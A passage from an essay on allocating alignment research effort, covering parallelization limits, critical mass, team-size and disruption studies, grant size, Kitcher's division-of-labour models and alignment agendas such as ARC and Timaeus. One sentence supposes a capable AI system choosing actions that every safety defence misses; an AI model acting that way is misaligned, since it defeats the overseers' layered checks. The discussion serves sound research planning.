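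*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that λ can't stay constant as researchers are added without limit, because a constant λ implies that enough researchers could finish any project in ten minutes. A robot factory won't double its productivity that fast however many engineers join, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Some steps in experiments must wait for earlier ones, and people have to coordinate plans and combine results.

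The same happens in the earlier model with ten fixed years, where going from one agenda to five is equivalent to a λ of about 0.47, and going from ten to thirty to a λ of about 0.11. An estimate of λ from a field with a hundred people may therefore be badly wrong for the same field with a thousand.

### Why a young field is harder to measure

Even in mature fields, Erdil and colleagues report, researchers often cannot show that any measure of effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). In a new field, the estimate of λ can also depend on who is counted, because the number of specialists starts low and can grow much faster than the wider pool of relevant researchers. If progress doubles in speed while the number of specialists grows eightfold and the wider pool doubles, λ is one third when only specialists are counted and 1 when the whole pool is.

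Alignment already has this problem. Counting conference papers as progress and only the staff of specialist organisations as researchers gives a λ of about 5.5 for 2023 to 2025, which is absurd. The staff count leaves out too many researchers, and papers are a poor measure of progress for agendas that define success differently.

Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied" and suggests testing them with AI agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when extra agents start duplicating work.

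Some recent experiments come close to testing this. In *Agensh* (2026), groups of AI agents had six hours to reproduce existing software, and the average share of tests passed rose from 19 percent with one agent to 29 percent with 128. Treating that share as the amount of progress gives a λ of about 0.08, which is probably too low, since the remaining tests are likely to be harder. *AutoScientists* (2026) projects that nine agents would finish a set of machine-learning experiments about 3.25 times as fast as two, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.78. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), larger groups of agents wrote less code per agent but sent more public messages per agent.

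These agents knew what they were trying to produce and could test whether they had succeeded. Theorists who are still looking for the right concepts have neither advantage, so the figures are probably more relevant to engineering-heavy agendas than to the work Soares had in mind.

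## How many people does an agenda need before it makes progress?

The waiting-time models in the previous section let a single researcher keep an agenda going for decades. Research funders often doubt that this works, and talk of critical mass, the number of researchers below which an agenda makes little or no progress. The phrase covers four different shortages:

- too few people in one team to supply the skills and conversation that the work needs
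- too few teams to check one another's results
- too few senior researchers to train the people who want to join
- too little computing power, or too few tools, for anyone to run the experiments

An agenda may need collaborators, people to check results, training and equipment, and it can have plenty of one but lack another. A mathematician may prove a theorem alone, but nobody can safely build on the proof unless someone else knows the subject well enough to look for mistakes. Extra staff won't help a team that is waiting for access to a model. Most of the measurements cover how many people work together in a department or on a paper, and there is much less evidence on checking, training and equipment.

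### Department size and research quality

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) estimated critical mass for a range of disciplines using Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded the work that each university submitted in each subject. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into an average quality score, with weights of 1 for top-grade work, 3/7 and 1/7 for the next two grades, and 0 for the rest.

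Their model calculates a group's quality by adding up its members' strengths, then adding something for every pair who work together. Four people form 6 pairs and eight people form 28, so quality per head rises with size. At some size, which they call the breakpoint, people can no longer keep up with all their colleagues and the group splits into subgroups. Beyond it, quality per head rises slowly or not at all.

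Kenna and Berche define critical mass as half the breakpoint, based on how much a new recruit adds to groups of different sizes. Below the breakpoint, quality per head is *a* + *bN* for a group of *N* people, so the group's total strength is *aN* + *bN*². One more person adds about *a* + 2*bN*, since the recruit also improves colleagues' work. In a large group, quality per head levels off at *a* + *bN*꜀, where *N*꜀ is the breakpoint, and a recruit adds only about that much. The two amounts are equal when *N* is half of *N*꜀. A recruit therefore adds most to a medium-sized group, less to a large one, and least to a group below critical mass.

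| Subject | University groups | Breakpoint | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 4 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 12.5 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Biology | 51 | about 21 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| Physics | 42 | about 25 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | about 41 | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science | 81 | about 11, 33 or 49 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Three different breakpoints fitted the computer science data about equally well. Kenna and Berche take this as a sign that computer science contains several kinds of work, each with its own critical mass. Alignment probably does too, since it includes both mathematical theory and large experiments.

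Research doesn't stop below the critical masses in the table. In the model, quality rises steadily with group size up to the breakpoint, with no jump at the critical mass. Kenna and Berche also say that groups below the critical mass are vulnerable to extinction, but we cannot tell from one year's grades which groups later closed. Part of their evidence is that the smallest chemistry group had ten members, and they suppose that most smaller ones had already petered out.

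Each group also consists of everyone a university submitted in a subject, rather than people working on one agenda. The average applied mathematics group had 19 people, who may have worked on many unrelated problems. The data therefore suggest that an applied mathematician benefits from having half a dozen colleagues nearby, whether or not they share an agenda.

Larger groups may also be large because their good work brought them money and recruits. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but argue that it isn't the main cause. If it were, they say, size would keep rising with quality up to the maximum score, and there would be no breakpoint. This argument isn't decisive, because good departments may attract staff only until they reach some other limit, such as their university's budget, after which size would no longer track quality. *Academic research groups* (2015), which presents the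 model as the only theory relating research quality to group size, reports that multiple analyses based on citation counts found no evidence of critical mass.

### Do small teams start new lines of work?

Even if larger groups do better work on average, new agendas might still come mostly from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans tested this on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). Their 2019 *Nature* version covers 65 million works and counts teams of three or fewer as small, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

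A paper's disruption score depends on which papers later authors cite. Suppose 100 later papers cite the paper, something in its reference list, or both. If 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to earlier work.

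Wu and colleagues found that papers became less disruptive with every added team member. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5 percent, but their papers were 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Teams of ten were 50 percent more likely than either to write a highly cited paper, usually one that developed an idea already prominent in the field. Small teams do different kinds of work, which explains part of the gap in disruption, but nearly two thirds of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author and allowed for subject matter. Successful work by small teams often became the basis for later success by large ones.

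The only consistent exceptions to the result were disciplines such as engineering and computer technology, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings. The data for papers covered only journals, so they are least informative about the kind of research that most resembles alignment.

Funders may also not get more disruptive work by supporting small teams. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers are cautious, applicants write proposals to suit them, or small teams feel bound to the plan that was funded.

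*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) argues that the small-team advantage is mostly an artefact of the score. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list automatically lowers the score. If the paper in the example above had listed more references, 10 of the 60 papers might cite one of those too, and another 100 papers might cite the added references but not the paper. The score would fall to (50 − 30) / 200 = 0.1, although the paper itself was no different.

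Huang and Xie tested this by deleting references at random from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of reference-list lengths. The original score then rose with team size. They also designed a new score, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Larger teams were more disruptive on this score too, in four scientific domains and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new score was better than the original at identifying prize-winning research. Papers that won a Nobel Prize had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade.

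Lin, Yang and Wu replied in the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that the new score cannot recognise work that builds on earlier work. Lingfei Wu also worked on the original study. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself always yields a positive score, and most reference lists contain many of these. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, in sodium, soon after others had produced one in rubidium. Its original score is −0.55, which fits a paper that extended a recent discovery, but its new score is +0.61.

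Lin and colleagues also examined 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes. The original score rated 107 of them as developing earlier work, and the new score rated 106 of those 107 as disruptive. This weakens Huang and Xie's appeal to prizes, since a measure can separate important papers from ordinary ones without identifying which important papers were disruptive. Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists, and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers that strongly developed earlier work. But they don't discuss the test in which Huang and Xie deleted references and kept the original score, so that result stands for now. Huang and Xie concede that deleting references changes which ones remain as well as how many, and that the test doesn't establish a cause.

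Both papers are recent preprints, and they disagree about whether the original score depends on the length of reference lists at all. Until somebody settles that, the finding that small teams start new lines of work is weak support for keeping alignment teams small. The finding is also about the size of teams rather than agendas, and forty people could work on one agenda as ten teams of four.

### What larger grants buy

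*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large grants to a few researchers or smaller ones to many. Nineteen of the studies compared grant size with research performance. In 17 of these, larger grants brought no gain, a loss, or gains that shrank above a certain size. The other two found a benefit but didn't test whether it shrank as grants grew. Several studies suggested that funders would get more research by supporting many teams of about five to eight people.

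The size at which returns diminish varies widely. In a study of grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above $750,000. For mental health research grants, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million. Results from centres of excellence are mixed. Japanese centres published more in four of eight fields, and Scandinavian centres helped less-recognised groups more than already successful ones.

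An agenda may need a minimum size to make progress even if its gains shrink as it grows. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that the funding needed for critical mass may not be very high. Their evidence comes mostly from North America and biomedicine, and is based on counts of papers and citations. Unusual work can score poorly on these measures, which might make small grants look worse than they are. In a field without shared standards, an agenda may also score well because its work is easy to publish.

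Costly equipment is one of the better reasons for concentration. If a project needs a particle accelerator, dividing the money among twenty laboratories leaves none of them able to build one. Some alignment work is similar, because only researchers with access to the most capable models can study how those models behave during training. A theorist, by contrast, may need little more than a salary. Small grants of computing credits, such as those from Thinking Machines Lab, let a team of two run experiments it could not otherwise afford, so a team that lacks computing power does not always need more people.

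### When scattered groups become a field

A team of the right size can still work alone for years if no other team uses its methods. One sign that this isolation has ended is that researchers from separate groups start writing papers together. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings and found that small, unconnected groups joined into one large network. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) estimated how many authors each of nine fields had when this happened. The estimates range from 18 for H5N1 influenza to 6,285 for sustainability science, with 61 for prions, 171 for quantum computing and 915 for string theory in between.

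No single headcount marks the start of a field. A better sign may be whether authors gain more collaborators, on average, as the field grows. In string theory, according to Bettencourt and Kaiser, the number of links between authors grew as the number of authors to the power 1.36, so doubling the authors raised the links per author by about 28 percent. Of the fields in their earlier work, only cold fusion, the claim of room-temperature nuclear fusion that other laboratories failed to reproduce, showed no such rise. Its researchers published papers but didn't form a connected community.

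These fields were mostly already recognised as fields, which makes success look more regular than it is. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) instead used software to sort 189,000 condensed-matter physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, scattered groups of co-authors joined into a loose chain and then a dense network. In the others, the process stopped partway or never began. In research on the mechanical properties of materials, for example, Citron and Way found no large connected group even after two decades, though the topic may be productive anyway. Joint papers are also only a sign of shared methods, so a funder who paid rival groups to write papers together would get the papers but not necessarily the shared methods.

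In 1972 the sociologist Nicholas Mullins described how one such community, the phage group, formed. The group studied viruses that infect bacteria, and its work helped to begin molecular biology. It started around 1940 with a handful of people, chiefly the physicist Max Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria. In Mullins's account, a few researchers with a common approach grew into a wider network, then clusters of colleagues and students, and finally a specialty with its own institutions.

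Two of the group's decisions addressed a lack of checking and training. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven viruses so that laboratories could compare results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory taught newcomers the methods, which let a few founders train more people than their own laboratories could hold. But Mullins studied a group that succeeded, and small groups that made similar decisions and faded would have left less evidence for a sociologist to find.

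### Three alignment agendas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, works on theory. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives it four full-time equivalents, which is between Kenna and Berche's critical masses for pure and applied mathematics. ARC wants to explain mathematically why a trained neural network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to predict when the behaviour will change. For this to work, finding an explanation must not be much harder than training the network. In 2026 ARC's executive director thought this was less than 50 percent likely. He also thought ARC had about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its researchers obsolete.

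Four people were enough to produce a falsifiable claim, and ARC's director thinks they may learn within a year if it is false, but they were not enough to settle it in five years. ARC is the only organisation McAleese lists under theoretical AI safety research. Other theorists work on agent foundations, but from different starting points. If ARC doubled its staff, it would get through more of its programme, but it still might not have an independent group able to find its mistakes. A grant to a separate team of four could provide one, if four suitable people exist.

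ARC also housed a team that tested what AI models can do. That team left in 2023 and became METR, which had 31 people in 2025, according to McAleese. AI companies and governments can use test results immediately, and it is easier to hire people for work that already has a method, so the difference in growth does not show that testing is the more promising agenda.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory as a branch of mathematics before alignment researchers took it up. Timaeus, a non-profit set up in 2023, uses it to study how structure emerges inside a network during training. Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant and a first round of research assistants, and McAleese estimates that it had about eight people by 2025. In its founding announcement, it said that a shortage of senior researchers and mentors was holding AI safety back. It planned to work around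 this by bringing in established mathematicians and scientists and by piloting a university course.

Watanabe's theory gave the agenda some critical mass that its own headcount doesn't show, because the theory already had results and people who could check the proofs. But this didn't establish whether the theory mattered for alignment, and Timaeus was open about that. Its research assumes that important structures in neural networks form in sudden transitions. When it started, nobody knew how common such transitions are, or whether they would make a good target for alignment. Researchers had to answer those questions with experiments on networks, which is different work from proving theorems.

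Interpretability is much larger. McAleese counts 122 full-time equivalents there, spread over ten organisations, including Timaeus. Apart from Anthropic, these range from Goodfire, with 29 people, to two organisations with two people each.

Outsiders have also repeated and extended some of this work. In autumn 2023, Anthropic and a smaller group outside the company reported, within weeks of each other, that a tool called a sparse autoencoder could split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. In 2024, Google DeepMind publicly released a large set of these autoencoders. Much interpretability research uses models that researchers can download, so two teams can test a claim on the same model, as the phage group could with its seven viruses. ARC's conjecture and the early claims about transitions in training lacked this advantage.

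The history doesn't support the idea that an agenda needs about a hundred people before outsiders will check its results. The smaller group that reported on autoencoders had only a handful of people, and it could do the work because suitable models and methods were already available. Interpretability may also have grown large because its results were easy to reproduce. McAleese's staff numbers cover a single year, so they can't show whether the growth or the reproducible results came first.

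## Why back agendas that look less promising?

The director of ARC, the small theory group described in the previous section, thinks an idea its programme depends on is more likely false than true. Someone who wanted the best odds of personally working on a successful approach would probably go elsewhere. Philosophers of science have used models to try to work out whether a field would be better off if everybody reasoned that way.

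### Kitcher's argument

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins by imagining a day in the 1780s, when chemists were moving from the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance, to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher supposes that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory that afternoon. A "philosopher-monarch" in charge of the chemists would instead want some of them working on each theory.

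One of Kitcher's two real cases is Joseph Priestley, who went on defending phlogiston when only a handful of chemists still did. Kuhn thought it probably unreasonable of Priestley to hold out so long, but Kitcher argues that it was no bad thing for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every last chance. The other case is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Geologists eventually accepted that continents move. Du Toit is the more persuasive example because he turned out to be right, but many people who defend an unpopular theory turn out to be wrong, and the time they spend on it counts against supporting such work.

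Scientists can believe one theory and work on another, so one might reply that nobody has to be irrational. Kitcher thinks this only shifts the problem from what scientists believe to what they work on. A lone researcher who wants to find the truth has the same reason to work on the likeliest theory as to believe it. Working on a less likely theory makes sense only because other people are already working on the likelier one.

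### Two agendas and a hundred researchers

The argument depends on diminishing returns, which an example with invented numbers can show. If *n* researchers work on agenda A, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/30)). For agenda B it is 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/30)), so B is half as promising as A with the same number of researchers. With unlimited staff, the chances would be 0.6 and 0.3. Thirty researchers bring an agenda to 63 percent of its maximum chance, and sixty bring it to 86 percent.

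If all 100 researchers in a field work on A, the hundredth raises A's chance of success by only 0.07 percentage points, because A is already close to its highest possible chance of success. If that person worked alone on B instead, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds would rise by about 0.4 points. When the two outcomes are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *P*ᴀ)(1 − *P*ʙ), where *P*ᴀ and *P*ʙ are the chances for each agenda.

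| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 58% | 0% | 58% |
| 69 | 31 | 54% | 19% | 63% |
| 50 | 50 | 49% | 24% | 61% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 29% | 29% |

The best split, 69 on A and 31 on B, gains a modest five points over putting everyone on A, though the gain would be different in a larger or smaller field. The split also protects against ranking the agendas wrongly. If B is really the one with the ceiling of 0.6, the split still gives a 55 percent chance, compared with 29 percent if everyone works on A. Alignment has no agreed standard for ranking agendas, so this protection may be worth more than the five points.

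Variety alone doesn't help, though. B is worth a first researcher only if its ceiling is above about 5 percent. Suppose a funder leaves 70 people on A and spreads the other 30 over ten agendas, each with three people and a ceiling of 5 percent. The chance of at least one success is then 56 percent, lower than if all 100 had stayed on A.

Kitcher also considered what a community gains by committing early. In his model of two rival theories, one of which is true, a community that puts everyone on the true theory gets a payoff *u*₁, and one that puts everyone on the false theory loses the same amount. A divided community gets a smaller payoff, *u*₂, if one theory overcomes its problems and the other does not, and otherwise gets nothing. With enough people for both theories, dividing is better when

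*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. If *p* is 0.6 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the community should divide when *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ by less than 0.3. For example, it should divide if the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, but commit to the more likely theory if they are 0.7 and 0.3.

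Both of Kitcher's models assume that people can recognise a success. Alignment researchers often can't, so backing more agendas creates more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If each of ten independent agendas had a 5 percent chance of being wrongly accepted as a solution, there would be about a 40 percent chance of this happening at least once. But rival groups also have a reason to look for mistakes in one another's claims.

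### Who would volunteer for the weaker agenda?

A monarch could order people to work on B, but Kitcher argues that ambition can produce a similar split when researchers choose for themselves. Suppose each researcher wants a prize for the discovery, and everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win it. A researcher's chance of winning is then the agenda's chance of success divided by the number of people on it.

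In the example above, each of 100 people on A has a 0.58 percent chance of winning the prize, while the first to move to B would have a chance of about 1 percent. If people keep moving until it no longer improves their odds, 78 end up on A and 22 on B. The chance of at least one success is then 62 percent, almost as good as with the best split. This calculation leaves out who gets the prize if both agendas succeed.

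Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, examines the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets all or nearly all the credit. He explains it as a way of distributing resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule looks unfair to runners-up, but the fear of coming second gives researchers a reason to avoid a crowded agenda.

The mechanism can break down when an agenda needs a critical mass. Kitcher repeated his analysis with returns that grow slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings and reach them at 30 people. Putting everyone on A then gives a 60 percent chance of success, and any split with at least 30 on each gives 72 percent. But a single person who leaves A for B gets a 0.1 percent chance of the prize, against 0.6 percent for staying, so nobody moves. If eight people moved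 together, each would gain, and others would then gain by following them. Kitcher concluded that a science can benefit from laboratory directors with the authority to move a whole group at once.

Both mechanisms are probably weaker in alignment than in chemistry. Researchers who disagree about what would count as a solution can't easily agree on who reached it first. Newcomers often work on a mentor's agenda, whatever their chance of a prize. Some people also join the field because they fear a disaster, and they care more that someone succeeds than who it is. They should choose the agenda where they add most to the field's chances, which may be an unpopular one. To do that, they would need to know how many others work on each agenda, but the available counts differ widely.

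Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that whether a community divides its research well depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on the invisible hand of researchers' motives. In alignment, the nearest thing to Kitcher's monarch is a large funder such as Coefficient Giving, which can pay a group of eight to start work on B but can't know the chances of success that the monarch knows.

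### Searching without a map

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, researchers compete for a known goal and can estimate their odds. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought most research doesn't work this way. In their example, one group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, another put these into a strand of DNA, and a third used computers to study their stability. Each group's success gave the others more to do, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure ended the race to find it.

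To model this kind of research, Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists moving around a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach to a topic, which combines a question, instruments, methods and background theory. The square's height represents how significant that approach's results would be. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists don't know where the hills are, and can find them only by exploring or by using the trails that others leave, which stand for publications.

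Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find a slope. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. The mavericks did far better than the rest. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of the simulations, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches that the community explored from 17 to 28 percent. That seemed more than ten people could have done by themselves, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had also helped the followers get unstuck. They suspected that being a maverick requires more resources, since mavericks can't borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment, and so recommended many followers with a few mavericks.

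*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) attributes most of that advantage to programming errors. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time, and a follower with nobody nearby stepped back and forth between two squares forever. With the errors corrected, 100 controls, who took no notice of one another, explored 67 percent of the worthwhile approaches in 200 rounds. In the same time, 100 mavericks, who deliberately avoided one another's work, explored 37 percent, and 100 followers explored 23 percent.

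Alexander and colleagues also recorded the followers' progress separately. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the share of worthwhile approaches that the followers found fell from 23 to 21 percent, so the mavericks added only what they found themselves.

Alexander and colleagues then tried a population in which everyone follows the same rule of steering away from anyone who gets too close. A hundred of these researchers found both peaks in a median of 37 rounds, compared with 54 for mavericks. They therefore distinguish between people working on different projects and people having different temperaments or strategies. A field can spread over many agendas without mavericks if its members notice where others are working and keep some distance. The criticism undermines the argument for recruiting mavericks, but not Kitcher's argument for spreading people out.

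The last test by Alexander and colleagues used landscapes in which the value of one choice depends on many others, as the value of an instrument depends on the theory behind it. In the most rugged of these, researchers who copied each other's successful changes did no better than researchers who worked alone. On a smoother landscape, copying cut the time needed from about 995 steps to about 253 in one version of the test. Nobody knows which kind of landscape a real field has. They also point out that if explorers sometimes report a good approach as worthless, mavericks may stay away from it for a very long time. This could happen in alignment, where researchers sometimes drop an agenda without publishing why.

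Other researchers have disagreed about how much of the original model survives. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports reproducing the results in another programming language, but also that small changes to the agents' rules can matter a great deal. Alexander and colleagues dispute that the rules in the program match the rules in the article, and reproducing the results does not show that they do. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible modelling choices and built a different landscape model, in which a community does gain from having both explorers and followers, though not unconditionally. Because the answer changes this much with the details, the landscape models are a weak basis for deciding how many unconventional researchers to fund.

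### When agendas fail together

Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that the two methods could never both succeed, and wrote that he could reach qualitatively similar conclusions without this assumption. He was right, but without it the gain from splitting researchers varies a great deal. If the ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances that each agenda's approach is sound, and *n* researchers on a sound approach succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/30), then putting everyone on A still gives a 58 percent chance of success. The best split depends on how the two approaches are related.

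| Relation between A and B | Chance that B is sound if A is not | Best split (A–B) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't both be sound | 75% | 60–40 | 74% |
| Independent | 30% | 69–31 | 63% |
| Both need an assumption with a 70% chance of being true | 11% | 81–19 | 59% |
| B is sound only if A is | 0% | 100–0 | 58% |

The case for B therefore depends on how likely B is to work if A fails. If B is sound only when A is, the 69–31 split gives 56 percent, which is worse than putting everyone on A. An agenda with lower odds may still be a better second choice if its premises contradict those of the leading agenda.

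Many alignment agendas assume that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, so they could fail together if that assumption is wrong. Funding one group that rejects the assumption would reduce this risk more than funding five more groups that share it. That group must still have a real chance of success, unlike the ten weak agendas in the earlier example.

Researchers often disagree about which agendas share a weakness. One critic argued that the newer alignment organisations, including Redwood Research, ARC and Anthropic, differed from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but took correlated approaches, because they all worked within current machine learning and the ideas of the theorist Paul Christiano. A reader answered that the institute's theory of agents and Anthropic's interpretability were "wildly different". This didn't rebut the critic's claim, which was that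 the newer organisations resembled each other, but the critic conceded that the explanation had been poor. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the accuracy of the columns in the table above depends on guesses.

### Many partial methods or one winner

All these models calculate the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, but alignment may require several to succeed together. For example, a company might need both a training method that makes harmful behaviour rare and a way to test whether the method has worked. If the training failed, there would be nothing worth testing, and nobody could trust the training without a test.

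If A and B must both succeed, the chance of success is the product *P*ᴀ × *P*ʙ. Putting everyone on A gives zero. The best split is 50–50, which gives 12 percent, while 69–31 gives 10 percent. The ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 affect the size of the product but not the best split, so B's lower ceiling is no reason to give it fewer people.

Safety might also come from several imperfect defences, each of which stops some failures that the others miss. If *P*ᴀ and *P*ʙ are the shares of failures that A and B catch, and they miss failures independently, the formula for at least one success gives the total share caught, so the best split is again 69–31. In this case, partial progress has value, so an agenda may help even if it never reaches its goal. However, the defences would not miss failures independently if a capable AI system looked for ways around them, because it would choose actions that every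 defence misses.

If one successful agenda is enough, a funder can close an agenda that is now very unlikely to succeed. If the work needs several parts, closing an agenda means that somebody has to supply its part another way. Agendas are even harder to judge separately in the kind of research Weisberg and Muldoon describe, where each group builds on the others' results, because stopping a seemingly minor line of work may also stop the next step of a more successful one.

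### Attempts to broaden alignment research

Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, started a programme called Refine in 2022 to produce new approaches. He thought none of the existing ones would fully solve the problem, and wanted "significantly more people attacking it" from different angles. He complained that newcomers in other training programmes learn from established researchers and pick up their way of seeing the problem, which makes it hard to invent a different one.

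Refine paid five people for three months. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the basics of alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas and getting detailed criticism. Shimi acted as a general mentor, so nobody had to join a mentor's agenda. He accepted that most of the ideas would be wrong, but hoped for "productive mistakes" that others could build on.

He had described the group as the first cohort, but no second one followed. Two of the five participants went on to help found organisations. Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal, a small group that worked on the theory of agents, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus. That is a high proportion, but four of the five had already worked closely with alignment researchers or thought about the problem a lot on their own, so they might have done the same without Refine. Timaeus also built its agenda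 on Watanabe's existing mathematics. The programme is weak evidence that three months of training can produce new agendas, and with five participants it could hardly have been strong evidence either way.

Kidd (2023), who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, also wanted more breadth. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, he argued that the field should pursue "agendas with decorrelated failure modes", which are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. He also argued that it needed more plans, especially for the worst case, partly because time might be short. He thought organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they grow beyond what their managers can handle.

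But Kidd doubted that the field had enough people to lead these agendas. Engineers and research assistants were fairly easy to train or hire, he wrote, but people who could take charge of a plan for making AI safer were scarce. He said that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not find or train more research managers. When one researcher able to lead joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute hired five people at once, after a long hiring freeze. This matches Kitcher's critical-mass model, in which people move to a new agenda only if somebody can bring a group along. If good leads are scarce, then with each new agenda the field loses whatever its lead would otherwise have achieved, which is more than the average researcher in the toy example would have achieved.

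Kidd and Shimi disagreed about mentors. Kidd thought good mentorship was the best way to produce research leads, because mentors know many things they have never written down and can steer people away from predictable mistakes. His advice was to "download, but don't defer". He pointed out that MATS participants had published useful criticisms of their own mentors' agendas. This shows that mentored researchers can think independently, but Shimi's concern was with replacing agendas, which is harder than criticising them.

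OpenAI has made a similar argument for outside research. In explaining its grant to the Alignment Project, it wrote that progress towards very capable AI may depend on breakthroughs that change what the alignment problem looks like. In that case, the field would need people already doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the companies. OpenAI spends much of its own alignment effort on methods that it hopes will scale as models improve, so the grant is a hedge in case its main strategy fails. But the outside work may not be uncorrelated. A cryptographer who takes the grant and studies a current language model may depend on the same assumption as OpenAI's staff.

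### The argument from convergence

Some researchers think that agreement is a good sign. John Wentworth said in an interview that people's views tend to become more similar the longer they work on alignment, and that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant started from very different directions but arrived at basically the same problem of how people's concepts arise and what makes an abstraction a good one. A reader concluded that if researchers each find the same approach the most promising, they should stick with it and not switch "simply to 'change things up'". The solution might also lie further along an existing path, in which case somebody has to keep going.

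Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when they reached it independently. Suppose three researchers each have a 50 percent chance of finding the most important question, and otherwise pick one of ten less important ones at random. If all three independently choose the same question, there is a 99 percent chance that it is the most important one. If there was instead a 20 percent chance that they all took the question from one source, which was as likely to be wrong as right, that probability falls to 66 percent. Wentworth, Christiano and Garrabrant belonged to a small community and could read one another's work for years, so their agreement on a question is some evidence that it is important, but much less than three independent discoveries would be.

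Researchers who agree on the question can still use different methods. Shimi used two of the same people to illustrate diversity. He described Wentworth as approaching alignment like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, with each noticing things the other would miss. If they are working on the same question, this diversity protects the field against one method failing, but not against the question being the wrong one.

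## What evidence would justify consolidating around one paradigm?

Agreement among a few researchers who read one another's work is weak evidence for moving a whole field onto one approach. Results would be better evidence, but how much the field needs depends on the decision. Hiring three more people to try an idea requires less evidence than abandoning every alternative.

### Working on an approach and accepting it

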